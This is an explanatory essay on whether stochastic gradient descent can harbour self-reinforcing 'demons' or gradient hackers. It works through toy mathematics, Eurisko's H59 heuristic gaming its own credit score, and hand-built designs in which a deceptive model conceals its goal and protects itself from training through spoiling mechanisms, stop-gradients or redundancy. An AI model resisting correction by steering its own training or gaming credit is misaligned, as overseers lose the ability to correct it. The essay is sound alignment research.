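# Whether stochastic gradient descent is too precise an optimiser to harbour self-reinforcing demons

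## What a demon is and what gradient descent does

Training a neural network is a search for good values of its parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The search starts with random values and changes them little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its many variants. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether such a search can produce a demon, a pattern that arises by chance, grows by exploiting the search's flaws, and slows or diverts the search.

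SGD calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss. Sceptics about demons infer from this precision that a pattern which raises the loss cannot survive. Their opponents reply that an exact slope at one point does not determine the rest of the path, and that a feedback loop can develop along the way.

### The update rule

At each step, gradient descent multiplies the gradient of the loss by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. The gradient ∇L has one entry per parameter. Each entry, a partial derivative, is the rate at which the loss changes when only that parameter changes.

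Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures the loss as the height of a landscape in total darkness. To find low ground, you put a ball down at rest, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. You stop the ball each time because in plain gradient descent it carries no speed from one step to the next. For a small step size η, the loss falls by about η times the squared length of the gradient, with a correction of order η². So a small enough step always lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. The method finds only a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it, which may be well above the lowest point of all.

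The program computes the gradient by backpropagation, which takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the network on some data and stores every intermediate result. The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input, at each stage multiplying the derivative it already has by the derivative of the preceding operation. All the earlier stages share the derivatives of the later ones, so the program computes each of them once. Together, the two passes take a small multiple of the computation of a single forward run, however many parameters there are. Nudging each parameter in turn and running the network again would take P + 1 runs for P parameters (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025).

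Credit assignment, working out how much each parameter contributed to the loss, involves no guesswork. A network with two parameters is enough to show this. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and target. With an input of 2, a target of 1, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives an intermediate value of 6, an output of 3 and a loss of 2. In the backward pass, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is the error, 3 − 1 = 2. The derivative for w₂ is the error times the intermediate value, 2 × 6 = 12. The derivative for w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input, 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ moves to 2.98 and w₂ to 0.38, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.80.

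With a step size of 0.1 instead, the gradient is the same and just as exact, but the loss jumps from 2 to about 12.1 because the slope changes along the way. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along a given direction, and at this starting point it is 36 along w₂ and only 1 along w₁. For a network with many parameters, mathematicians collect the curvatures in a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that large eigenvalues mean sharp, steep directions and small ones mean flat regions.

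The same small network also has a flat direction and a saddle point, two features that come up throughout the debate. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A flat direction is a way of changing the parameters that leaves the loss the same or nearly the same, so the gradient along it is zero or close to zero. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, both derivatives are zero, although the loss is 0.5 and its minimum is zero. Raising both parameters to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.48, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it to 0.52. A saddle point is a point like this, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

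"Stochastic" refers to random sampling. Using all the training data for each step would take too much computation, so the program computes the gradient on a small random sample, called a minibatch. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the minibatch gradient as the true gradient plus a random error that averages zero and has a variance inversely proportional to the minibatch size. This error can help the parameters leave a local minimum. In Hanada's example, several training pictures of huskies have snow in the background, and the loss over all the data has a local minimum that corresponds to "snow means dog". That minimum disappears in a minibatch without those pictures, so the parameters can move out of it.

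SGD is precise in the sense that backpropagation gives the exact derivative (up to rounding) of the loss on one minibatch, at one setting of the parameters. The derivative describes the effect of a vanishingly small change and gives no information about the loss landscape a hundred steps further on.

### The ball and the walls

The idea of a demon starts from that gap. The alignment researcher John Wentworth introduced it with a fable in *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020). A ball rolls down a high-dimensional hillside. Just to one side is a steep drop, behind a small bump that random jolts should eventually carry the ball over. But the bump grows taller as the ball rolls, until no jolt is likely to be enough. The path narrows, twists and flattens, and the ball ends up creeping down a very slight slope between high walls.

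The walls began as chance bumps beside the path. Sometimes two bumps close together push the ball in different directions, and the one that prevails keeps steering it. The ball therefore tends to end up next to bumps that control its course well, because they are taller or turn it away from competing bumps. Over time, barriers replace the bumps, and demons replace the barriers. A demon in this fable almost stops the ball's descent, which saves height for a sharp drop whenever a competitor's wall comes near.

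Nothing rebuilds the hill in this story, because the loss landscape is a fixed function for a given network and dataset. A wall can "grow" only in the sense that it is higher further along the path. One commenter complained that the fable left out how demons arise and how they could shape the hill at all, and Wentworth conceded that it was hard to be more concrete without a good mathematical description of how they arise. DaemonicSigil (2020) soon tried to supply one in *Tessellating Hills*, using a toy loss function.

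Measurements of real loss landscapes don't settle whether roads narrow as they do in the fable. Zhou and colleagues tracked curvature while training language models of 93 and 170 million parameters, and found that the largest curvatures started high and then dropped sharply as the landscape widened around the model. That is the opposite of the fable, though they also cite earlier work in which small networks moved from flatter regions into sharper ones. Their pictures of the widening are slices along one random direction, which could easily miss a steep rise in loss along a few particular directions.

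Wentworth's fable illustrates a pattern with four parts. First, an optimisation process is running, here some variant of gradient descent. Second, the search is imperfect, since gradient descent uses only local information. Third, something exploits the imperfection, as when the high walls cut the ball off from the steep drop. Fourth, in a rich enough search space, a feedback loop can make the exploitation more and more effective, until a new optimisation process appears with goals quite different from those of the original.

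Wentworth's main evidence that this ever happens comes from chemistry. A chemical system drifts towards states of lower free energy, roughly by making small random changes and keeping those that lower it. The search is local, and barriers often separate low-energy states. Early in the Earth's history, some chemicals happened to raise or lower those barriers in a way that led the system to make more of themselves. This feedback loop continued and produced life. Wentworth also cites selfish genes and company managers who learn to look good at the expense of profit.

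These cases show that demons are possible in some searches, but none of the searches computes a gradient. When a commenter suggested that techniques such as simulated annealing (a search that accepts some uphill moves in order to escape local minima) exist to fix this problem, Wentworth answered that any less-than-perfect optimiser should be vulnerable, and that simulated annealing was modelled on the physics of the chemical example. On this view, the demon's form would depend on what information the optimiser has and what it takes to keep information from it. The chemical case therefore carries over to SGD only if a demon can use the information that SGD lacks.

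Another commenter doubted that demons pose much danger to an algorithm running offline. An attacker can take a living thing's resources and use them to grow stronger. A training run can at worst waste computing time, and its operators can return to a saved checkpoint or restart from a new random point. This is a fair point, but it assumes the operators can tell that something has gone wrong.

### Why a demon is not just a local minimum

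Gradient descent often gets stuck at poor solutions, and that alone doesn't call for a new term like "demon". One commenter asked exactly how these twisting walls differ from a simple crater-shaped pit.

Wentworth replied that the important difference between a demon and an ordinary local minimum is the process that brings the ball there, not the shape. Bumps compete in that the ball will end up rolling along at most one of them if they run in different directions, and the bumps that steer it most effectively are the ones that stay beside it. The commenter then restated this in terms that Wentworth's critics could also use. A search prone to local minima falls into the first one it meets, or perhaps the first that is big enough, whereas a search that harbours demons in effect compares many candidates and keeps the best at steering. Wentworth calls this selection process, which produces the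 demons, the secondary optimiser.

A demon's success at steering now has to make it steer more effectively later. A wide basin doesn't meet this condition. It catches more starting points than a narrow one, so one could say that training "selects" for wide basins, but catching more points doesn't make the basin any wider, and nothing accumulates.

Wentworth thinks demons can arise if bumps that steer the ball well tend to keep doing so further along. They probably can't if the surface is mere noise, with its height at one point barely related to its height nearby. He left the rest open, and asked which measurable properties of a search space produce the instability. According to a further comment, the walls may not need to be high, because a saddle point would act as a dead end if something limited the directions in which the ball tends to move.

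Demons need not be intelligent in Wentworth's usage, though the fable makes them sound clever. Wentworth was "agnostic on demonic intelligence" and focused on the process that produces demons. In the chemical example, evolution is the secondary optimiser, and the demons are cells and enzymes, which needn't understand anything. One reader objected that a feedback loop is not yet an optimiser, so an account of demons should focus on their deliberate choices to reinforce themselves. Wentworth's looser usage is more useful here, because the question about SGD is whether a loop can form at all, and requiring deliberation would rule out most candidates by definition.

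### Eurisko

The best-known case inside a computer program comes from Eurisko, which predates modern deep learning (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). Eurisko discovered concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb for finding further concepts) in fields from number theory to designing fleets for a war game. Each concept had a numerical Worth of up to 1000, which rose and fell with the concept's record. Heuristics were concepts, so they had a Worth too, and when Eurisko ordered the rules for a task, it put those with a higher Worth first, other things being equal.

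One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not tell why at first, but then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture with high worth appeared. George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) reports that H59 performed no useful function while its Worth kept rising. Safeguards were hard to build because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards written in it. Lenat eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

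The story entered the discussion of demons when a commenter on Wentworth's post brought it up, using wording from the LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox. In that version, the heuristic records itself as the author of other heuristics that had proved valuable, and Eurisko then uses it more often. Lenat's text has conjectures instead of heuristics. It doesn't say that Eurisko then used H59 more often, though the preference for high Worth makes this plausible. For decades outsiders had little besides Lenat's account to rely on. In 2023 White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the program was in a Stanford archive, and another enthusiast has since got it to run.

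The same commenter came to doubt that H59 was a demon, reasoning that Eurisko would probably have stayed stuck with that one trick even if left running forever. If no better cheat would ever have displaced H59, it was a "mere" local minimum and not part of a wider competition. The doubt seems right on the evidence in Lenat's paper, which describes one heuristic that reached the top of the scale and no succession of ever better ones.

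Eurisko does clearly show an exploitable credit system, because credit was an entry in a slot that any heuristic could write to. In SGD, backpropagation computes each part's share of the credit from the loss, so no part of the network writes its own share. The lesson of H59 therefore carries over to neural networks only if there is some other way to exploit how credit is assigned.

### Demons and gradient hackers

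Two related ideas are easy to confuse with Wentworth's. The older one shares the name. Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, used "daemon" for a goal-directed reasoner inside a learned program. The reasoner makes good predictions only as long as this serves its own goals. Ordinary training on a hard task may produce such a daemon, without any flaw in the search or any feedback loop.

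The other is the gradient hacker. *Gradient hacking*, by Evan Hubinger, defines this as a trained model that is itself an optimiser, has a goal different from the one it was trained on, conceals this, and deliberately acts so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. It might do so to keep training from correcting its goal. To succeed, it would need some understanding of training and of how its behaviour affects the gradient. A demon needs no such understanding. The walls in the fable have no plan, and exist because the ball kept rolling beside whatever steered it.

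This distinction affects what counts as evidence against each. If today's models turned out to be too weak to plan their own updates, that would count against gradient hackers but not against demons. A proof that blind feedback loops die out under SGD would not rule out a model that chooses its outputs with the next update in mind.

### Four questions to ask of a candidate

Since people have used the word for many things, it helps to have a fixed test for any pattern that someone proposes as a demon:

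1. Does it strengthen itself? Its presence now must make a stronger version of it likely later in the run. Persistence alone is not enough.
2. Does it compete with other patterns, so that the search keeps those that steer it best?
3. Does it exploit a flaw in the search, such as the restriction to local slopes?
4. Does it make the loss worse than it would otherwise be?

An ordinary local minimum fails the first two criteria. H59 meets the first and third, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second. It probably meets the fourth if "loss" means wasted effort, although Lenat gives no figure for how much effort it wasted.

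Some healthy learning meets the first two criteria. In the two-parameter network above, the derivative for w₁ is proportional to w₂ and vice versa, so each parameter moves faster when the other is large. If two such chains run side by side and both start small, the one with the head start tends to grow faster and take over fitting the target. This is self-reinforcement with competition, but the winner grows because it lowers the loss, so it is not a demon unless it also leads the search somewhere worse.

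The word "worse" in the fourth question has two possible meanings, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. It can mean that deleting the pattern now would lower the loss. Such a pattern is a parasite, and an exact gradient seems well suited to removing it. "Worse" can also mean that training would have reached a lower loss by another route if the pattern had never formed. In Wentworth's fable, the ball always rolls downhill, but the demon keeps it from reaching a steep drop. The gradients along the ball's path don't reflect that missed drop.

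## The case that gradient descent leaves a parasite no shelter

Sceptics about demons have their strongest case against parasites, since deleting one would lower the loss at once. Beren Millidge made the sceptical case in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), which the AI company Conjecture published. Millidge was writing about gradient hackers, but the argument concerns how any structure that raises the loss could escape correction, so most of it also applies to parasites that have no plan. Millidge concludes that under an ideal form of gradient descent, and on data that the model can't influence, a gradient hacker probably could not form or last "for an appreciable length of time".

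### Five properties of the update

The argument rests on five properties of gradient descent, each of which rules out a trick that might work on another kind of search.

Each step of gradient descent corrects every parameter at once, so a harmful circuit can't shield any part of itself if it has a differentiable connection to the loss, meaning that small changes in its parameters change the loss smoothly. This applies to the circuit's inner workings, its connections to the input and the rest of the network, and everything between it and the loss.

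Millidge uses "maximal" to mean that the parameters move in the direction of steepest descent, not just in some direction that lowers the loss. This rules out offsetting damage in one place with an improvement in another. Living things depend on this kind of offsetting. The second law of thermodynamics requires total entropy (roughly, disorder) to rise, but an organism can keep itself orderly by burning food and creating more disorder outside. Gradient descent doesn't allow this, because to first order each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of how much the other parameters are lowering it. This weakens Wentworth's chemical example as a guide to SGD, since the chemical system also only had to lower its free energy overall.

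The update is stateless too. It depends on the gradient now and keeps no account of the past, so a circuit can't "bargain" by raising the loss today and lowering it by more tomorrow. Nor does it help a circuit to have been useful for the first ten thousand steps if it does harm at the next one. (Most practical optimisers add momentum, a decaying average of past gradients, so this property holds strictly only for the plain method.)

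Gradient descent is a first-order method, so it uses the slope for each parameter and ignores how changes to several parameters interact. One imaginable defence is a tripwire, where correcting one part of a circuit causes a huge loss through another. Millidge writes that gradient descent will "blithely trigger the tripwire and then optimize away the consequences".

The fifth property is that gradient descent is infinitesimal. A cliff right beside the current parameters doesn't affect the derivative, whatever step size the program uses, so a circuit can't protect itself by sitting next to one either.

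The first two properties are strengths of gradient descent, and the other three are limits on what it can detect. Threats and promises have no effect on it because it can't detect them. But the same limits are why the ball in Wentworth's fable rolls past the steep drop.

### Why tripwires fail

The tripwire was among the earliest proposals for gradient hacking. Hubinger suggested that a model could check whether its objective still met some criterion and fail badly if it didn't. Any change to the objective would then cause failure, so gradient descent would leave it alone.

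*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) uses the definition of a derivative to show what is wrong with this example. If a tiny increase in a parameter raises the loss, then to first order an equally small decrease lowers it by the same amount. A model can't create a steep penalty that begins immediately on both sides of the current value, because the loss would need a sharp kink there. A penalty that begins a little further away doesn't affect the slope at the current value. Hubinger told the post's author in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed the example.

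A smooth valley is still possible, and it can hold a parameter in place if nothing else pulls on it. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo considered what happens when something else does pull. Suppose training is increasing some trait of an agent because the trait improves performance, and the agent fails on purpose to prevent this. If it fails only above a sharp threshold, the gradient keeps pushing the trait towards the threshold until a step crosses it, and the trait then bounces back and forth. If failure instead becomes more probable as the trait increases, much the same bouncing occurs, because an agent that learns from rewards gets no signal from a failure that hasn't happened. If the agent fails a little more for each increase in the trait, the trait settles where the harm from failing balances the benefit of the trait, and the agent keeps failing in small ways.

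The balance in this last case doesn't hold if training can also change the penalty. Let x be the trait, b the benefit per unit of x, and s the strength of the penalty, so that the loss is −bx + sx²/2. For a fixed s, x settles at b/s. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is x²/2, which is positive unless x is zero, so every step weakens the penalty and x gradually rises. The penalty can only hold x back by raising the loss, and that increase produces the gradient that weakens the penalty.

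Ngo expects this kind of pressure to reduce either the agent's commitment to failing or its ability to notice changes. An intelligent and determined agent might be hard to weaken this way, he adds, because many slightly different versions of it would also favour gradient hacking, but a blind parasite lacks this defence.

Hubinger replied that he was most worried about a deceptive model with nearly perfect loss. Training then doesn't push x in any direction, and the model only has to resist random drift and the optimiser's built-in bias towards some solutions. In the formula, b is zero, x stays at zero, and the derivative for s is zero too. The gradual penalty works here, as Hubinger said it would. Ngo doubted that the case matters much, because real tasks are too complex for perfect scores and developers can keep setting harder ones. Either way, it isn't a counterexample to the claim about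 parasites, because a penalty that never operates doesn't raise the loss, so there is no harm for the gradient to remove.

### A parasite with two parts

If a harmful circuit makes another part of the network, X, produce wrong outputs, Millidge expects gradient descent to counter this in five places at once. It would break up the circuit's internal representations, scramble the inputs that trigger it, and weaken its connections to X. It would also make X respond less to the circuit and reduce X's influence on the final output.

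In the smallest example, which has two parameters, the rest of the network gives the right answer and the parasite adds an error to it. The parasite's signal has strength p and reaches the output through a connection, or gate, of strength g. The error is gp and the loss is (gp)²/2. The loss's derivative with respect to g is gp², and its derivative with respect to p is g²p. Both derivatives are positive when g and p are positive, so gradient descent reduces g and p at the same time. For small steps, we can treat training as continuous, with time t equal to the step size times the number of steps.

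If g and p both start at 1, they stay equal and the error falls as 1/(1 + 2t). It halves by t = 0.5, again by t = 1.5 and again by t = 3.5. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before because each parameter's derivative depends on the other parameter, and both are shrinking. The same dependence that speeds up growth in a useful chain of parameters slows the decline of a parasite, and almost 5% of the error remains at t = 10.

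Now let g start at 1 and p at 0.1, so that the signal is weak but the gate is wide open. The error starts at 0.1 and falls almost exponentially, to about five millionths by t = 10. Nearly all of the change happens in p. The gate only closes from 1 to 0.995, and there it stops, because the derivative for g contains p² and p has gone to zero. One can find the stopping point without following the whole path. The rate of change of g² is −2g²p², and so is the rate of change of p², which means that g² − p² never changes. It starts at 0.99, and when p reaches zero, g must be the square root of 0.99. (This is a simple case of a more general conservation law.)

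So training removes the harm but not the whole circuit. Millidge's claim that gradient descent optimises away every element of a bad circuit "independently" is too strong. Backpropagation calculates each derivative separately, but the size of each one depends on the other elements, and once the weakest element is gone, gradient descent no longer acts to remove the rest. The leftover open gate adds nothing to the loss, so it is not a parasite, but some later change could put it to use.

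A parasite that depends on more parameters isn't always removed faster, either. If the error is the product of five parameters that all start at 1, it falls as (1 + 8t) to the power −0.625. It falls faster at first than the error from a two-part parasite, but by t = 10 about 6% of it remains, slightly more than with two parts.

The argument is strongest at the last layer of a network. This layer usually takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the usual losses are convex functions of its weights, meaning that the loss never curves downwards along any straight line. If a convex curve ends lower than it starts, its initial slope is at least as steep as its average slope. Suppose that setting a parasite's last-layer weights to zero would lower the loss by an amount D, and that the vector of those weights has length v. Moving the weights towards zero must then initially lower the loss at a rate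 of at least D/v. A parasite that raises the loss through trained last-layer weights therefore always faces a gradient against it, and this minimum rate is higher the more harm the parasite does for a given size of weights.

That guarantee does not extend to the deeper parameters, because the loss is not generally convex in them. Removing a parasite there can require passing through settings with a higher loss. For example, the loss might be 0.1 with the parasite and zero without it, but rise above 0.1 on every path between the two. All five of Millidge's properties hold at such a point, yet gradient descent stays there and the parasite survives at an ordinary local minimum. The parasite doesn't grow stronger, so it is not yet a demon, but its survival shows that an exact gradient is not enough to rule out all parasites. The strong claim must therefore be narrowed: a parasite can survive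 only where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss.

### A parameter with two jobs

One objection to the argument is that a single parameter may be both useful and harmful. Its derivative then sums the two opposing effects, and if the useful effect is stronger, training will strengthen the parameter and the harm along with it.

Suppose a parameter s should equal 1 for one part of the task but also leaks, through a connection of strength p, into another part where the right output is zero. The loss is (s − 1)²/2 + (sp)²/2. If p is stuck at 1, training sets s to 0.5, so half of the useful output is missing and the other part receives an equal amount of harmful output. The loss is then 0.25 and the gradient with respect to s is zero, although harm remains, as the objection predicts.

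The reply is that other parameters can separate the two jobs. If training can also change p, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is s²p, which is positive, so p shrinks towards zero. As the leak closes, s rises to 1 and the loss falls to zero. Harm of this kind lasts only if no parameter, or combination of parameters, affects it separately. When p is stuck, the harm remains because the network is too limited to do both jobs well. Even then, s isn't a parasite, because deleting it would raise the loss from 0.25 to 0.5.

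The reply assumes that the separating parameter has a gradient to follow. Such a parameter is likely to exist in a large network, where many parameters lie between any shared component and the things it affects, but none of the five properties guarantees it.

### Why evolution offers more shelter

Evolution has no counterpart to the backward pass. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and a harmful gene can spread if it is inherited along with beneficial ones, or if it can get copied without benefiting the organism.

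Meiotic drive is the clearest case of the latter. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of an organism's two versions of a gene a 50% chance of entering any given egg or sperm. A meiotic driver is a piece of DNA that is passed on more than half the time. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Male house mice with one copy of a group of linked genes known as the t-haplotype pass it on to 90–100% of their offspring. The t-haplotype appears to interfere with the swimming of sperm in general while partly restoring it in the sperm that carry the t-haplotype. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant, yet in some populations about 30% of mice carry the t-haplotype. In maize, plants with one copy of an abnormal chromosome 10 pass it on through their eggs to about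 70–83% of their offspring, although two copies reduce both seed production and pollen viability.

The t-haplotype fits the pattern of a demon better than Eurisko's H59 does. It has acquired at least four separately evolved genetic elements that contribute to drive, and five reversed stretches of chromosome keep them together by preventing the usual shuffling of genes between paired chromosomes. It competes with the ordinary version of the chromosome, exploits the way organisms pass on their genes, and harms its carriers' offspring. Other genes evolve to suppress drivers, and Presgraves and colleagues explain that a suppressed driver must evolve a new way to drive or decay through mutation.

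None of this has a direct counterpart in gradient descent. The parameters of a network don't reproduce, so no parameter can become more common than its effect on the loss would justify. Gradient descent also doesn't bundle changes together. If a mutation lowers the loss by 0.03 through one parameter and raises it by 0.01 through another, a search that selects only on the total will keep both changes. Gradient descent would move the first parameter in the same direction as the mutation and the second in the opposite direction.

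Millidge extends the contrast to computer programs. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and often mixes them. The Metropolis method proposes random changes to a single candidate, accepting those that lower the loss and sometimes those that raise it. Millidge says both methods find some way down but not the steepest, which leaves room for trades between parts of a network. He predicts that gradient hackers would probably "show up much more clearly" if people trained networks with genetic algorithms, but he cites no experiment to support this.

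A mathematical result by Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) complicates the prediction. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, they analysed a single network by randomly mutating all its parameters at once and using the Metropolis rule to accept or reject each mutation. They proved that, for small mutations, each parameter drifts at a rate of −βσ²/2 times the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, plus random noise of variance σ² per step. Here σ is the typical size of a mutation, and a higher β means less tolerance for mutations that raise the loss. The first term is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, so averaged over many runs, the random search follows the same path as gradient descent.

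The reason is that every mutation draws a new random number for each parameter, so a harmful change that got through alongside a helpful one has no lasting tie to it. Over many mutations, the rule keeps slightly more helpful than harmful changes to a given parameter, and the effects of the other parameters average out. Whitelam and colleagues confirmed this numerically with a network of eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced.

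With small mutations, the Metropolis method moves in the same average direction as gradient descent, so Millidge's contrast must be about noise. When the rule accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average movement per step has length σ/√(2π), spread across all N parameters, while each parameter also wanders randomly with variance σ²/2. If the derivatives are all about the same size and don't change, it takes about πN mutations before a parameter's steady movement exceeds its random wandering. For a network with a million parameters, that is roughly three million mutations, whereas backpropagation finds the direction in two passes. In the meantime, a slightly harmful structure can easily survive by luck. Whitelam and colleagues also found that with a fairly tolerant acceptance rule, single runs looked little like the path of gradient descent, although their average resembled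 it.

The equivalence fails for large mutations, and it doesn't cover populations of networks that exchange information or searches that change a network's architecture. Many genetic algorithms have at least one of these features, and so does biological evolution. Millidge's prediction may well be right for them, but the lasting bundles and the copying process would make such searches easy to exploit, not just the lack of a derivative. This also weakens the argument that SGD must produce demons because evolution produced selfish genes, since SGD lacks most of the features that made those genes possible.

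### Attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand

Millidge limits the argument to ideal optimisers and to training in which the model's outputs don't affect its future training data, which excludes reinforcement learning. Practical training clips large gradients, averages over minibatches and makes slow progress where the landscape is very flat or badly curved, and Millidge thinks a gradient hacker might exploit any of these. Some networks also contain stop-gradients, operations that pass information forward but send no derivative back, so parameters that act only through them receive no updates. Millidge argues that engineers could find most of these weak points by inspection, since they know where the stop-gradients are and can check which gradients the program keeps clipping. The exception is a circuit whose effects cancel out across a minibatch.

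People who have tried to design a gradient hacker have mostly ended up looking for something like a stop-gradient. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long online discussion at EleutherAI, an open research collective, in which participants tried to write the weights of such a network by hand. The proposed network contains an honest part that does the assigned task, a malicious part with a task of its own, and a mechanism that spoils the honest part's output whenever the malicious part does badly. The assigned task might be to classify scientific papers, while the malicious part learns to predict each paper's abstract from its body. If getting better at predicting abstracts were the only way to reduce the spoiling, gradient descent would train the malicious part to do its own task.

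Gradient descent has easier options, however. It can make the hidden task trivial, or switch off the spoiling mechanism. The designer must therefore protect both the definition of the hidden task and the spoiling mechanism from updates, while still letting derivatives pass through the mechanism to the malicious part. The EleutherAI post considers four ways to protect a piece of a network, and each has a drawback:

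- The designer can use structure that is fixed in the architecture instead of learned. This works only if the architecture happens to contain the right structure.
- The network can learn something that acts as a stop-gradient, such as a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere but still passes information forward. It isn't obvious that training could find a staircase or would keep it stable. A stop-gradient in the spoiling mechanism would also cut off the malicious part's own training signal.
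- Another part of the network can depend on the protected piece, so that any change to the piece does damage and training reverses it. The piece must then already be the best use of its parameters for that other part, or it will drift towards whatever suits the other part better.
- The network can multiply the piece's output by zero. No gradient reaches the piece, but the piece has no influence on anything either.

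The third option is for the parasite to defend itself by deliberately making a parameter serve two functions, as in the earlier case. This fails for a similar reason, since a structure is protected only to the extent that it is useful.

A commenter on the post suggested redundancy as a fifth option. If two copies of a circuit each suffice to cause the harm, changing either one alone makes no difference, so the derivative for each should be close to zero. The reply was a short proof. Suppose neither copy receives any gradient whenever the two agree. Then changing both together doesn't affect the output either, so the output is the same whatever value they agree on, and the copies can't convey anything.

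The proof is correct, but it assumes that the gradient is zero at every value on which the copies agree, and a parasite needs it to be zero at only one. Let the copies have strengths a and b, and let the error be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals 1 if either copy is fully on. When both are fully on, both derivatives are zero although the loss is high, but this equilibrium is unstable. If both copies start at 0.99, their shortfall from 1 grows almost exponentially, and the error halves by about t = 4.6. If the circuit also acts through a trained weight in the last layer, that weight shrinks from the start, and the error halves by t = 0.7 even with both copies fully on. It is also hard to explain where the spare copy would come from. When redundancy came up under Ngo's post, one reader objected that the parts of the network that use the circuit would settle on whichever copy suited them slightly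 better.

*A toy model of gradient hacking* describes one construction that does work on paper. It mixes a good model, which has zero loss, with a bad model that can read the good model's share of the mixture, w, and performs worse as w increases. Suppose the bad model's loss is 0.2/(1 − w) − 0.1. This is 0.3 when the shares are equal and 1.9 when the good model's share is 90%. The post treats the mixture's loss as the weighted average of the two models' losses, which here is 0.1 + 0.1w. This falls as w falls, so gradient descent keeps shifting weight to the bad model, even though the good model alone would have zero loss.

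Commenters questioned nearly every assumption. One pointed out that a model's loss on given data shouldn't depend on a mixing weight that isn't one of its inputs, and that training would normally change the bad model's internal parameters too. The same commenter showed that a mixture's loss needn't be the average of its parts' losses, and the post's author struggled to think of a concrete task for which it would be. The objection about internal parameters is decisive in this example. If training can also change the number 0.2 in the bad model's formula, and the models start with equal shares, that number falls ten times as fast as w. The bad model's loss then reaches zero when w has fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.485.

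Failed attempts to build gradient hackers are weak evidence that they are impossible. Millidge tried to build small ones by hand and failed, but he allows that he may not have been creative enough. The discussion at EleutherAI produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Developers have run a harder test by training models directly to keep their safety properties under further training. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo that protection, although better methods may make it last longer.

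## The case that an exact gradient can still feed a demon

The hand-built gradient hackers failed because they raised the loss at the current parameters, which is exactly what the gradient measures. To get past that, a demon has to slow the search without raising the current loss. DaemonicSigil built an example in 2020 from a loss function that fits on one line:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x)

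The vector x has 17 components, x₀ to x₁₆. The term −x₀ stands for the task, and it lowers the loss without limit as the ball travels further along x₀. "Splotch" is DaemonicSigil's word for a fixed pattern of hills made by adding five random waves. Each wave has a wavenumber for each of the 17 directions, a whole number between −2 and 2 that determines how rapidly the wave rises and falls in that direction. Because the wavenumbers are whole numbers, the hills repeat every 2π in every direction.

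Each of the other 16 components sets the strength of its own splotch, because xⱼ multiplies splotchⱼ. All the components start at zero, so the splotches initially contribute nothing. With ε at 0.0025, neighbouring hills look almost identical. But if the ball travels 20π (about 63) along x₇, the multiplier on splotch 7 changes by 0.16.

At each step the program computes the exact gradient, moves the ball 0.2 in the steepest downhill direction, and adds random noise about as long as the step. It uses no momentum or weight decay. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other components wandered. Then a combination of splotches became self-reinforcing and grew drastically, though its growth slowed after step 3,500. From about step 4,000 the ball was stuck in a local valley. These figures come from a single run.

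The ball can stop even though the −x₀ term pulls equally hard everywhere, because the waves also depend on x₀ and their slope can cancel the pull.

### The drift from a single wave

DaemonicSigil explained the growth in words. A splotch may have a ridge that deflects some of the motion along x₀ into another component. If splotch 7 deflects the ball towards larger x₇, it becomes stronger and deflects the ball more. A single wave is enough to calculate this effect:

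L = −x + a·y·cos(px + qy)

Here x corresponds to x₀, y is the dial, a is the wave's basic strength, and p and q are its wavenumbers. If the steps are small enough to treat the motion as continuous, and time is scaled so that a ball would advance by 1 in x per unit of time without waves, gradient descent moves x at a speed of 1 + apy·sin θ and y at a speed of −a·cos θ + aqy·sin θ, where θ = px + qy.

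The ball drifts in y because the waves change its speed. At a constant speed, the sines and cosines would average out and y would have no net change. With p = 2, q = −1 and a positive y, the slope of a wave that climbs in the direction of travel pushes the ball backwards in x and upwards in y. Past the crest, the slope pushes the ball forwards in x and downwards in y. The ball moves more slowly while it climbs, so it is pushed upwards for longer than it is pushed downwards, and y gradually increases.

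Averaged over a whole wave, and keeping terms up to a², y drifts at a rate of

−(a²q/2p) · (2 + (p² + q²)y²).

A larger y makes the wave steeper, and a steeper wave both pushes harder sideways and slows the ball more, so the growth depends on the square of y. Once y is well above 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. By contrast, when the two-part parasite starts with equal parts, each halving of the error takes twice as long as the last.

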